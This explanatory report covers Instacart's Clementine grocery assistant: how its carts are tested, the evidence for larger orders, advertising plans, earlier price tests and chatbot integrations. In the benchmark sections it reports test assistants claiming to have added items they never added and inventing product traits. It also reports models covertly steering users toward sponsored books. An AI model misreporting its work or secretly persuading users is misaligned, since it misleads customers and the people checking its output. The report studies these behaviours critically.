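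The parent can also use the review to supply facts the software doesn't have. On recipe pages that outside apps create, Instacart separately lists ingredients the customer may already have. If the parent already has half a box of suitable crackers, removing crackers from the cart saves $6 and may bring the order within budget even after fees.

A customer can easily check quantities and the total on the screen, such as two packs of turkey and $39, and the checkout page adds the fees. Allergens are harder to check because the screen shows the same catalog data that the assistant used. Instacart describes the assistant's allergen information as "for reference only", and most customers won't see the packaging until the order arrives.

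For allergies, the most important check comes after payment. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Sarah's story*, which includes advice on buying groceries online, recommends choosing familiar brands and not allowing substitutions. It also recommends reading the ingredient list before putting the food away, when preparing it, and again before serving it to the person with the allergy.

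## How well the carts and the sales claims hold up

Instacart hasn't published an error rate for Clementine's carts. A good test would follow each cart from first draft to delivery, because different mistakes appear at different stages.

| Stage | What to measure | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft cart | Share of the required products present, and share of the cart the customer wanted | Products that match the words but don't suit the meal |
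| Draft cart | Share of carts that respect every limit on price and diet | Errors in the catalog, such as an unlisted allergen |
| Draft cart | Amount in the cart compared with the amount needed | Food the household already has |
| Customer's review | Share of products removed, swapped or changed in quantity | Mistakes the customer overlooks |
| Store | Found rate | Products that are in stock but wrong |
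| After delivery | Refunds and complaints | Problems customers don't report |

The lunch cart for two children should contain eight packages, including two each of turkey and yogurt. Suppose the assistant adds only one pack of yogurt and includes two unrequested boxes of granola bars. The cart then has nine packages, seven of which the parent wanted, so its recall is 7/8, or 88%, and its precision is 7/9, or 78%. Engineers need both numbers because low recall suggests that the search misses products, while low precision suggests that the assistant adds too much.

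Violations of strict limits, such as a peanut allergy, need to be counted separately, because in an average, a cart with peanut crackers would count the same as one missing a pack of yogurt.

Edits and refunds are harder to interpret. Customers may remove ketchup because they already have some, not because the assistant made a mistake, and they may overlook a real mistake, such as a second bag of apples. Refunds also cover bruised fruit and out-of-stock items, which aren't the assistant's fault. It would help to compare them with refunds on carts from the same stores that customers filled by searching for items themselves.

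### Uber's two layers of testing

Uber has published more about its testing than Instacart has. According to Biyani and colleagues, a small change to a model's instructions can improve results for recipe requests but worsen them for simple shopping lists. Uber's engineers therefore run the old and new versions of Uber Cart Assistant on the same large set of requests before accepting a change. They wrote some of the requests themselves and adapted others from difficult ones by real customers, removing identifying details.

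In the first layer, fixed rules check everything that has a definite answer. They can verify that the expected products are in the cart, that "12 eggs" produced one carton, that every step preserved a price limit, and that the system failed in the intended way when it couldn't meet a request. These checks give the same result every time, but they cover only what an engineer thought to write down. A rule that requires crackers in the lunch cart would reject rice cakes, even though they would work just as well.

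In the second layer, a language model acting as a judge rates the search words, how well the assistant kept to the customer's limits, the written reply and the overall experience. It can accept the rice cakes. Uber calibrates this judge with human input. Presumably, people rate a sample of carts and engineers adjust the judge until its ratings are close to the human ratings. Uber hasn't published how close they are, or what scores its carts get.

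Studies of other AI judges suggest that they do well on narrow questions. Li and colleagues tested agents on shopping with budgets and coupons. Two people independently graded 30 answers, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three AI judges each matched at least 97% of the resulting 700 decisions. Agreement was lowest, at 91% to 95%, on how well the answer was presented. All 30 answers came from one agent, so the judges may do worse on answers from other agents.

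*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) compared two AI judges on up to 300 conversations. The judges' scores for whether the assistant took the right actions, which fixed rules partly determine, had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was only 0.49 for whether the assistant asked the right questions. Judges like these would therefore be a poor guide to whether an assistant should have asked the parent what "no nuts" meant.

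Uber's engineers sometimes conclude that the judge is wrong and the cart is fine, and then they rewrite the judge's instructions. This is reasonable, but it can raise scores without improving the carts. A fixed set of carts graded by people would guard against this.

Neither layer, as described, covers what happens after the customer pays. Even if a cart passes every rule and the judge rates it well, the shopper may be unable to find an item such as yogurt.

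### Hands-on tests

No journalist or independent tester appears to have published a test of Clementine in the three months since its launch. News coverage mostly describes its features, although Engadget advised customers to review Clementine's suggestions before checking out. Customers may have posted complaints on app stores or complaint sites, but without knowing the total number of orders, readers can't tell from those posts how often Clementine goes wrong.

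The closest test is of Instacart inside other companies' chatbots rather than of Clementine itself. In *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, Schwartz (2026) ordered groceries through both chatbots for the technology site TechRadar. Both got the order right but differed at checkout, and TechRadar concluded that Instacart's integration still needed work.

In November, the French technology site Clubic published a test by Grumiaux (2026), *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, in which ChatGPT filled a supermarket pickup cart without a mistake. Grumiaux questioned whether the result was worth the preparation, permissions and share of the ChatGPT usage allowance it required.

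These results are encouraging for AI grocery shopping in general, but they are weak evidence about Clementine, which has more of Instacart's data and may use a different model. A single order is also too small a sample to show how reliable the carts are, since a reviewer would have a 50% chance of getting a perfect cart even if half of all carts contained a mistake. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one cart in 20 has a mistake, a tester would need about 60 perfect carts in a row.

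### Shopping agents in simulated stores

Researchers can run hundreds of orders in simulated stores without paying for the food. In an early example, *ShoppingBench* (2025), Wang, Xiao and colleagues at Alibaba built a store with more than 2.5 million real products from the online retailer Lazada and wrote 3,310 shopping requests, 900 of them for testing. GPT-4.1 did best of the 17 existing models, completing 48.2% of the tasks.

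| Task for GPT-4.1 | Average match per product | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Find a product from its description | 83.6% | 59.6% |
| Work out which product a question refers to | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Find one seller for several products | 79.2% | 46.4% |
| Use a voucher and stay within a budget | 72.8% | 30.4% |

The middle column shows how well the chosen products matched the intended ones in title, price and features. In the budget tasks, the agent usually chose products close to the right ones but completed fewer than a third of the orders correctly. Wang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on GPT-4.1's successful attempts, and it did about as well as GPT-4.1. Low scores therefore partly reflect a lack of training on shopping tasks.

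GPT-4.1 is now far behind the leading models. Later tests have used stronger models, but their tasks differ, so comparing scores across tests doesn't show whether performance has improved or declined.

For *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), 35 experts wrote 145 difficult tasks. Each has many requirements, and some tasks involve safety risks. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76%, but the tasks are closer to researching an unusual purchase than to buying lunches.

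In *Shopping Companion* (2026), agents had to recover a customer's preferences from earlier conversations and apply them to a new purchase. GPT-5 succeeded 64.5% of the time, and most of its failures came from checking too little or using its tools incorrectly. Every model did relatively poorly at combining several products within a budget, which a grocery assistant also has to do.

The coupon tests by Li and colleagues help explain why combinations are hard. Agents failed about 5% to 7% of the individual requirements for what to buy, depending on how many requirements a task had. But the average task had more than ten of these, and about a third of the baskets missed at least one, averaged over all the configurations tested. Agents failed most often on whether the products worked together, then on quantities. In the lunch cart, such mistakes would include buying 20 slices of bread and cheese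 for only five sandwiches.

An assistant can also run into problems during a conversation and still end with a correct cart. In the study by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, a language model played customers who each wanted a particular set of products from a catalog of 10,000. Eight fairly small, freely downloadable models served as the assistant. In 100 general shopping conversations each, they produced exactly the right cart 30% to 57% of the time. Each model also handled 50 grocery conversations, but the researchers don't report separate cart scores for those.

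The records of these conversations reveal several different failures:

- One assistant told a customer that it had added a cap and a beanie, but it hadn't changed the cart.
- Another found everything the customer wanted but filled the cart with 28 different products instead of 15, including nine of one product when the customer had asked for one.
- A third built a perfect cart after describing some licorice as "slightly crunchy" when the catalog called it chewy.

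The licorice error is harmless, but the same kind of error would be dangerous if an assistant invented a claim that crackers were nut-free. A test that checks only the final cart would miss such invented claims.

These success rates may be too high for real customers, because the simulated customers knew exactly which products they were supposed to buy and sometimes gave the assistant a product's exact name when a search failed. A commercial assistant would probably do better than the one tested, because it can use a larger model and software built for the store. Prices and stock never changed during the test, so it leaves out much of what makes grocery shopping difficult.

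The newest results, from November 2026, are for shopping advice. For *CARTBench*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 169 real requests with conflicting, unclear or outdated needs, such as a gift for a date that has already passed. They gave ten models the conversation and a set of product records. An AI judge then checked the replies against 1,328 criteria, and an expert reviewed its assessments.

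GPT-6.1-Sol met 95.9% of the core criteria, such as respecting the customer's requirements and leaving open what the customer hadn't specified. It met only 29.6% of the criteria for excellent advice, such as useful comparisons and clear priorities, where Claude Opus 5 did best at 39.8%. The most common core failures were claims that the product records didn't support and unjustified assurances that a product would suit the customer. For example, a reply would make both mistakes if it recommended plain crackers as safe for a nut allergy when the record has no allergen information.

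So current models are good at understanding what a customer wants. Because Dai and colleagues supplied the products, their test doesn't measure how well a model searches a store or fills a cart. The older results suggest that mistakes in Clementine's carts are more likely to involve quantities, totals and products that have to go together. Instacart may avoid many of these mistakes with ordinary code, as Uber does, but only a test of Clementine could show whether it does.

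### Does Clementine make orders larger?

In its launch release, Instacart says that orders placed with Clementine contain more items on average than its typical basket and exceed its $115 average. It doesn't say by how much, so the differences could be small.

A footnote dates the figures to 30 June 2026, ten weeks before the launch. If that date applies to the whole comparison, the orders came from the earlier trial and the first 12 days of the wider release in June. Customers in that trial may not be typical of Clementine's current users.

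Nor does the claim show that Clementine caused anyone to spend more. Suppose half of all Instacart orders are weekly shops of $160 and the other half are top-ups of $70. The average is

0.5 × $160 + 0.5 × $70 = $115

People probably find an assistant more useful for planning a week's meals than for buying milk and bananas. If 80% of the orders placed with it are weekly shops, their average is

0.8 × $160 + 0.2 × $70 = $142

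That is $27 above the company average, even though every customer spends what they would have spent without the assistant. The number of items would rise for the same reason. Even if Clementine saved people money by cutting the cost of every order by 5%, its average would be about $135, which would still fit the claim.

According to PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026), Instacart took the larger orders in the trial as a sign that customers found the assistant useful and relied on it for their weekly shopping. If they did use it for weekly shopping, at least part of the difference in order size comes from the kind of order. The headline's claim that the assistant "drives" bigger orders goes further than this evidence supports.

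Comparing each customer's orders with and without Clementine would control for differences between households, such as large families being keener on meal planning. It wouldn't solve the main problem, because the same customer may use Clementine for the weekly shop and the search bar for top-up orders.

Average order value can also rise when customers combine orders. Someone who replaces two $70 orders with one $140 order doubles their average without spending more on groceries. And the average leaves out customers who try Clementine, give up and buy nothing.

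### A randomized comparison

Instacart could measure Clementine's effect on spending by randomly choosing which customers see it, then comparing the total spending, after refunds, of those who do and those who don't over about three months. That would be long enough to see whether customers who buy more one week buy less the next.

The comparison has to include everyone in both groups, even customers who see the Clementine icon and never tap it. Otherwise, it would again overrepresent people who were already planning a large shop. If the group with Clementine spends $3 more per customer and a tenth of its members use the assistant, the effect is about $30 per user, assuming the icon makes no difference to those who ignore it.

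Such a small difference is hard to detect because households vary so much. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × s² / d²

customers, where s is the standard deviation of spending and d is the difference to detect. If s is $400 over the three months and d is $3, the formula gives about 284,000 customers per group. Instacart had about 10 million customers in December 2025, so it could easily run this test.

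Instacart could measure how Clementine affects spending by showing a random half of its customers a prompt to try it. If the prompt persuades enough people to use Clementine, the difference in spending between the halves would show the assistant's effect on those people. Most customers already have access to Clementine, and this test would avoid taking it away from some of them, which might annoy them. Instacart should run the test soon because it began testing ads in Clementine in December, as PYMNTS reported, and later figures could mix the effect of the ads with that of the assistant.

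Experiments elsewhere suggest that order size may be the wrong measure of generative AI's effect on sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments with generative AI on a large international shopping site, involving millions of users and products. Sales rose mainly because more visits ended in a purchase, and the value of each cart played a smaller part.

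Suppose ten of a store's 100 visitors spend $50 each, for total sales of $500. If AI persuades an eleventh visitor to spend $50, sales rise to $550 but the average order stays the same, so average order value alone wouldn't show the increase. Groceries may work differently, since many people who open Instacart have already decided to buy food. AI might instead lead them to order more often or buy less from other stores.

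The available figures from grocery experiments are for narrower tools than Clementine. Instacart's low-stock warnings eventually raised customers' spending by 5.8%, and a trained language model increased the number of products customers added per restocking suggestion by 7.5%. The second figure doesn't show whether people spent more overall, since they may have added products they would otherwise have searched for.

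Even a proven increase in spending wouldn't show that customers are better off. The extra $30 might buy an ingredient they would have forgotten, or food they end up throwing away. The same experiment could also measure refunds, how long people take to order, and how many keep using Clementine after the first few weeks.

### Interest and control

Instacart's Harris Poll found wide interest in an AI assistant, while Gartner found that consumers were reluctant to let AI handle the whole purchase. Gartner analyst Greg Carlucci told Modern Retail that consumers "still prefer to maintain control of the experience". In August, EMARKETER's *Grocers race to release AI assistants* (2026) also reported that most consumers weren't convinced by chatbots.

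These findings are compatible, because someone can want ideas for dinner and still insist on choosing the chicken. If customers want control, a cart they change before paying may count as a success for Clementine, and few edits could mean that people aren't checking. The quality of the review screen may therefore matter as much as the quality of the first draft of the cart.

Surveys also can't replace figures on actual use. Carlucci advised retailers to check whether their AI tools are accurate and whether customers use and like them. Instacart said in June that it was making the assistant available to millions of customers, but neither that announcement nor the September release gives the number who used it or the share of orders placed with it.

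Instacart reports that customers start with simple tasks such as restocking and then "graduate" to recipes, but this may be true only of those who keep using Clementine. If 100 people try restocking, 70 never return and the other 30 go on to ask for recipes, the remaining users will fit Instacart's description even though most people gave up. The share of first-time users who order with Clementine again would show whether this is happening.

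## Advertising and prices inside the assistant

Even if Clementine doesn't make orders larger, Instacart can earn money from it by selling brands a place in its answers. In the third quarter of 2026, "advertising and other" already made up about 30% of the company's revenue ($331 million of $1,095 million), according to *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal* (Rijo, 2026). Instacart doesn't report the "other" part separately, but it is probably small, since the research firm Sacra quotes the company as saying that "substantially all" of the category in 2025 related to advertising.

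This revenue grew by 23% in a year, while the number of orders grew by 10%. Rijo calculates that Instacart now earns $3.62 of it per order, up from $3.23. Ads also cost much less to provide than deliveries. Sacra estimates that Instacart's advertising had a profit margin of 80% in 2021. If the margin is still similar, ads contributed about $265 million in the quarter before shared costs, well above the company's net income of $147 million.

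Brands pay for many of these ads because customers search and browse. A customer who asks Clementine for a week of lunches may never open a search page, so an assistant without ads could reduce the $3.62. Instacart therefore has a reason to put ads in Clementine even if doing so doesn't increase grocery sales.

### From three ideas to a first test

Instacart's head of advertising, Ali Miller, wrote in *Building for Value* that the assistant would start without ads so that the company could first learn how customers used it. The post described three early ideas, which Adweek's *Instacart Teases the 3 Ad Formats Coming to Its AI Shopping Assistant* (2026) reported on 18 June:

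- **Sponsored recipes and occasions.** A customer asks for gluten-free recipes for three people that take under 30 minutes, and the assistant suggests garlic bread from a brand of gluten-free bread.
- **Offers and deals.** When a customer wants to save money, the assistant shows coupons, free samples or discounts for buying more.
- **Product exploration.** A customer curious about new drinks sees a row of "gut-friendly sodas" that includes sponsored placements.

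Miller expected tests in the second half of the year. When Clementine launched without ads in September, Miller told Modern Retail that Instacart was "purposefully going slowly". The company planned to add advertising by the end of the year and later bring it to grocers that use Instacart Cart Assistant. On 3 December, 12 weeks after the launch, Instacart announced its first test of ads in Clementine, PYMNTS reported.

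The June ideas were only plans, so the test may use other ad formats. Miller also didn't explain in his post how Instacart would label the ads or whether a brand's payment could change which products go into a cart. The rule on payment matters most because a paid product inside the cart replaces one the assistant would have chosen, while a labeled offer beside the cart doesn't affect its choices.

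Some competitors moved faster. The supermarket chain Albertsons announced sponsored products in its conversational search on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Adds Sponsored Product Discovery to AI Grocery Search* (2026). Kroger launched its AI assistant in August and added ads to it that month. MediaPost's *Kroger Adds 'Product Listing Ads' In AI Shopping Assistant Results* (2026) calls them product listing ads, which promote individual products among the results.

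Kroger's format is closest to Instacart's row of sodas, because both let the customer compare the sponsored product with others before choosing. A sponsored recipe can influence the customer more, since it can change what they set out to buy. Kroger also sells its own brands and can profit from recommending them even when nobody buys an ad, which is another conflict of interest that Instacart mostly avoids.

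### What a cart can hide

Paid placement affects choices on an ordinary search page too. Instacart's *Securing your place on the digital shelf* (2024) told brands that consumers typically buy from the top rows. But the page still shows the other yogurts, while a cart shows only the one the assistant picked.

Many shopping lists don't name brands. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Walmart's assistant turned one such list into a $64.21 cart, choosing the brand wherever the list didn't name one. This doesn't mean that any brand paid to be included, but a customer who sees only the finished cart can't tell whether one did.

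In the lunch cart, the parent needed two packs of yogurt, at either $5 or $3 each. Suppose the maker of the $5 yogurt pays Instacart $1 when an order includes it. Choosing that yogurt costs the parent an extra $4 and brings the cart to $43, over the $40 limit. Even without the ad, Instacart would gain about 29 cents from the extra $4, because its fees from customers and retailers average 7.3% of what customers spend. The ad would raise that gain to about $1.29.

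The price limit would stop that swap if Clementine enforced it properly. It wouldn't stop the same swap in a cart without a limit, or in one where the total still came to $39.

A sponsored recipe can influence the cart before the assistant compares any products. If a customer accepts the garlic bread recipe, gluten-free bread becomes a planned item, and the sponsor's bread is an obvious match. The software that picks products could ignore advertising and still choose the sponsor's bread. The customer would need to know that a brand had paid for the recipe before accepting it, so a label on the bread alone would come too late.

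Ads can also affect later orders. If a household that has never bought yogurt on Instacart accepts a sponsored one, that brand becomes the only yogurt in its order history. The next request for "my usuals" could include it without the brand paying for placement, and so without an ad label. The household may like the yogurt, but software that learns from past orders can't easily distinguish a favorite from a product the customer didn't remove.

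Instacart could avoid most of these problems by building the cart without any information about what advertisers pay, then showing sponsored products separately for customers to add themselves. This would probably earn less per ad than automatic placement, since many customers would ignore the suggestions.

### Do relevant offers help the customer?

Miller argues that advertising at its best is "additive to the consumer experience". Customers can now explain what they want, so an ad can respond to an actual need. Miller also describes using language models to find products that go together. For example, customers who add salmon and lemon often add dill.

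A reminder about dill could save someone a second trip, no matter who pays for the reminder. A free sample may be a small brand's only way to reach people who would like its food. The garlic bread is a weaker example because it fits the request for a quick gluten-free recipe but wouldn't be a full dinner for most people.

A coupon can lead a shopper to spend more. Suppose a brand offers $1 off each $5 pack of yogurt. Two packs now cost $8, and Clementine can truthfully report a saving of $2. The other suitable yogurt still costs $6, so the parent who accepts the offer pays $2 more. The coupon would save money for a parent who already wanted the $5 brand. To help with a budget, Clementine would have to compare the discounted cart with the best cart it could build without the discount.

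Instacart could test whether ads help customers by randomly withholding them from some customers and comparing what the two groups paid for similar food, how often they removed the suggested products, and what they bought the next time. Clicks and sales wouldn't show whether an ad helped, because a misleading ad can produce both. If customers later bought the sponsored yogurt again at full price, with no ad, that would be decent evidence they were glad to discover it.

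### Experiments on sponsored suggestions

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a Princeton study of how strongly sponsored suggestions in a chat can steer people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

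| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

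Random choice would have produced about 20%. The accuracy column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little more effect than putting them first on a search page, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Telling the model to sell had a large effect. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way. For Clementine, the language model's instructions therefore matter at least as much as an ad's position. A labeled row of sodas with neutral descriptions is much less worrying than an assistant that promotes one of them.

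The persuasive models praised the sponsored books and wrote about 67 more words on each than on the others. They also added warnings to the alternatives or described them flatly. Conversations in which the models played down the alternatives more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. If the pattern carries over to groceries, anyone checking an assistant's claims about a sponsored yogurt would also have to check what it wrote about the cheaper one.

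Labels may make people somewhat less likely to choose sponsored books, but the result is uncertain. The labeled group chose them 5.7 percentage points less often, and the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The researchers also tested the two groups a couple of weeks apart, in separate studies. Even with a warning, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book.

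One finding partly supports Instacart's case. Participants could give up their book for $1, and those whom the model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have ended up with books they didn't want. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by only 1.2 in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call the effects modest, but only about a third of participants had kept their books before the disclosure, so the larger drop amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs. Instacart could lose some trust if customers found out later that a brand had paid for a suggestion.

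The effect could be weaker for groceries because people know which milk they like and pay for it themselves, while participants in this experiment expected a free book from a catalog full of unfamiliar titles. It could also be stronger, because participants had to pick a book, while a customer accepts a product in a ready-made cart by doing nothing. None of the five groups received a cart that the software had already filled, so the experiment can't show how much that default would influence choices.

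*LLMAdBench* (2026) cites another experiment, by Tang and colleagues, in which the 179 participants often failed to recognize personalized ads inside a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose them. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be a bad way to judge whether Clementine's labels work. Participants also tended to control the ads by asking the chatbot rather than through a separate disclosure screen.

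A short request from the user may sharply reduce sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 language models whose instructions nudged them toward sponsored products. Asking for a table was the strongest defense. On average, it cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten freely available models and to zero in two from OpenAI. The tests involved no human customers.

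A customer could try this by asking Clementine for a table of suitable yogurts with their prices. The table should help if the bias comes from the model's instructions. But if ordinary code removes the unsponsored yogurts before the list reaches the model, the table will contain only sponsored ones.

### The price tests and the FTC settlement

In 2025, Instacart faced a complaint that customers were seeing different prices for the same product. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, had 437 volunteers in four American cities look up the same groceries in the same stores at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and some people saw prices as much as 23% higher than others did.

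The differences came from price tests. In 2022, Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software runs such tests. According to Sacra's *Instacart ends item price tests*, a grocer could use the software to show similar customers different prices for the same product on the same storefront. A store might charge one group $3.99 for eggs and another $4.49, then compare how many people in each group bought them.

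Instacart first defended the practice, saying that only ten retailers ran the tests, that the tests were short and random, and that stores had long tried out prices in the same way. It also denied using customers' personal data to set prices. Random tests are less troubling than using people's records to charge more to those who seem willing to pay it. But a customer shown the $4.49 price for eggs still pays 50 cents extra, and can't find the lower price by comparing products when it is for the same carton on someone else's phone.

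On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It did not begin customer tests of the assistant that became Clementine until 2026. There is no evidence that Clementine sets prices or took part in the price tests.

Four days before the tests ended, the FTC announced that Instacart would pay $60 million in refunds to settle a separate case over how it advertised its service. The agency objected to the "free delivery" offers that came with service fees. It also alleged that a satisfaction guarantee promised more than most dissatisfied customers got, and that Instacart charged people for memberships after free trials without properly explaining the terms. Instacart denied wrongdoing. The settlement didn't resolve whether the price tests were legal.

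Two customers could still pay different amounts for the same eggs at the same shelf price if a brand gives only one of them a personal coupon. The brand would set the discount and Clementine would only show it, but the customer without the coupon would have as little chance of noticing the difference as the volunteers did.

### What customers and regulators can check

Customers can check some things in a single order, and the yogurt is a convenient example.

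- **Labels.** A label should identify a sponsored recipe as well as a sponsored product, and it should still be there when the customer reviews the cart. The absence of a label proves little unless Instacart's rules require one for every paid influence.
- **The unsponsored alternative.** The customer can ask Clementine for the best choice without ads, then search for yogurt in the same store. If a cheaper one suits the lunches equally well, the assistant should be able to explain why it chose the other.
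- **Unit prices.** A sponsored pack of four cups for $4 looks cheaper than a pack of six for $5, but it costs $1 a cup instead of 83 cents. For ten cups, the parent would need three of the smaller packs, at $12, or two of the larger ones, at $10.
- **The same request from two accounts.** Two people can send identical words at the same time, for the same store and delivery slot. They should compare the shelf prices separately from the products and coupons.

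Past orders and saved preferences can legitimately produce different carts, so the testers should compare new accounts with the same settings. They also need to repeat the comparison. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI services and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request.

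If Clementine picks at random between two equally good yogurts, two accounts would get different brands half the time, with no advertising involved. If each account made the request 20 times and one got the sponsored brand 15 times and the other five, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Even then, the testers wouldn't know whether the cause was an ad, Instacart testing some other feature, or some difference between the accounts.

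A regulator could check whether advertising raises customers' bills by asking Instacart to rerun a sample of real requests from its records. Instacart would run each request several times with brand payments in place and several times with them set to zero, to allow for random variation, and then compare the carts. The regulator would also need the language model's instructions, since a model instructed to favor a sponsor may do so even when the product ranking is neutral. If the carts built with payments in place regularly contained more expensive products, advertising would be costing customers money, even if the ads were labeled.

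## Competing assistants and the planned sale to DoorDash

Instacart can sell ads in Clementine only if customers start their orders there. They can also start on a grocer's own website, which may use Instacart Cart Assistant, or in a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Instacart's software fills the cart in all of these places, but who controls the data, offers and payment varies.

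| | Instacart's app or website | Grocer's site with Instacart Cart Assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the customer's data | Instacart, which sends order details to the retailer | The grocer and Instacart | The chatbot's owner has the conversation; Instacart has the account, past orders and cart |
| Who shows the offers | Instacart, which began testing ads in December | The grocer, through Instacart's software; Instacart plans to add ads | The chatbot's owner, using products Instacart suggests |
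| Where the customer pays | Instacart | The grocer's site, which runs on Instacart's software | Instacart |

### Ordering through a chatbot

The parent could ask Claude, instead of Clementine, for the five days of nut-free lunches. Claude can suggest Instacart, and once the parent links an account, Instacart finds products at a nearby store. The parent adjusts the cart in the chat. Kundu writes in *Instacart is now available in Claude* that the cart stays in sync with the customer's Instacart account, where they place the order.

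Gemini, Google's chatbot, works similarly. Kundu writes in *Instacart Brings Agentic Grocery Shopping to Gemini* that Instacart matches the request to products and Google displays them in its interface. One tap then takes the customer to Instacart to pay. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, also accepts changes such as "Increase quantities to serve eight" and sends customers to Instacart for checkout, as Kundu explains in *Instacart integrates with AI Mode in Google Search*.

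Instacart became available in ChatGPT in December 2025, in Claude in April 2026 and, according to Instacart, in Gemini on 19 May. It came to AI Mode later. Instacart announced the Claude and AI Mode versions for the United States only, whereas Clementine also covers Canada.

Kundu compares Instacart to the Domain Name System, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. In this comparison, the chatbot interprets the customer's request and Instacart turns it into a real cart. Unlike the internet, which shares one Domain Name System, a chatbot can use several grocery services. Anthropic added Uber Eats and Instacart to Claude on the same day, according to its *Nuovi connettori su Claude per tutti i giorni* (2026). If a customer has connected both, Claude shows both and ranks them by how useful they are for the request.

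In March 2026, an Instacart spokesperson said that only a very small percentage of the company's orders started directly through AI agents, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Instacart joined Claude and Gemini after that, so the share may have grown.

### What Instacart keeps from OpenAI

Hamburger told Modern Retail that OpenAI doesn't get the same level of data as Instacart's own assistant, but he didn't list what Instacart holds back. Instacart could still provide the personalized results it promises in chatbots if it does the personalizing on its own computers.

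Suppose the parent has bought the same nut-free crackers in eight of the last ten orders. Clementine could use all ten orders to choose crackers. If the request came from ChatGPT, Instacart could check the same orders itself and return only the crackers' name and price. OpenAI would learn which crackers Instacart recommended but not how often the household buys them.

Even limited results can reveal a household's preferences over time. If a chatbot asks for milk every week and Instacart always returns oat milk, the chatbot's owner could guess that the household prefers it without seeing any past orders. Hamburger also spoke only of OpenAI, so his statement doesn't cover how much Instacart shares with Anthropic or Google.

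Instacart sees only part of what the customer tells the chatbot. Anthropic writes that a connected app can't see a user's other conversations with Claude, and that Anthropic doesn't train its models on data from the app. This is good for privacy, but it can mean that a request reaches Instacart without important facts. If the parent mentioned a nut allergy to Claude last month, Instacart won't know about it unless Claude includes it in today's request or the parent has saved it with Instacart.

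Anthropic also promises that Claude will have no ads or paid placements. That promise covers Claude's own answers, but Instacart chooses which products to send to Claude, and Kundu doesn't say in the announcement whether a brand's payment can affect that choice. If it can, the parent would have the same reason to check the yogurt as in Clementine.

### Why OpenAI reduced checkout in the chat

In December 2025, OpenAI presented Instacart's ChatGPT app as the first grocery app in ChatGPT to include Instant Checkout, which let customers pay without leaving the chat. By late March, the app was sending customers to Instacart's website to pay.

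OpenAI had changed its approach that month. It wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that its original checkout system had been less flexible than it wanted. It would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products.

Weak sales seem to have been at least as important. Modern Retail cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. Etsy, one of the first merchants to join, told Modern Retail that it hadn't seen many sales from Instant Checkout, although ChatGPT did send it visitors.

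Daniel Danker, who had moved to Walmart from Instacart, told Wired that products sold inside the chat had one-third the conversion rate of those that required customers to click through to Walmart. The two groups contained different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap.

Danker thought customers disliked paying for one item at a time. They feared that five purchases would arrive in five boxes, and they often had other products waiting in their Walmart cart. This problem is worse for groceries, because an order may contain 20 products and the customer also has to choose a delivery time and what happens if an item is unavailable. Instacart said its own checkout let it account for stock, prices, substitutions, diets and budgets.

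Retailers also wanted control. A senior executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need live stock levels, coupons, loyalty programs, customer data collection and store pickup before it was ready. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana said that retailers want the chance to show customers their other products. If the chatbot handles the whole sale, the retailer supplies only the item the customer asked for.

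OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, with merchants processing the payments, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Google is still trying to bring more of the purchase into its own services. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* describes a cart that can hold products from several retailers. The underlying standard lets customers pay through Google or on the merchant's site.

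### What grocers can change in Instacart Cart Assistant

Grocers that use Instacart Cart Assistant can change its name, tone of voice and colors, connect their loyalty programs and add their own recipes. As a result, customers may never notice that Instacart supplies the software. The assistant runs on Storefront Pro, Instacart's system for building grocers' online shops.

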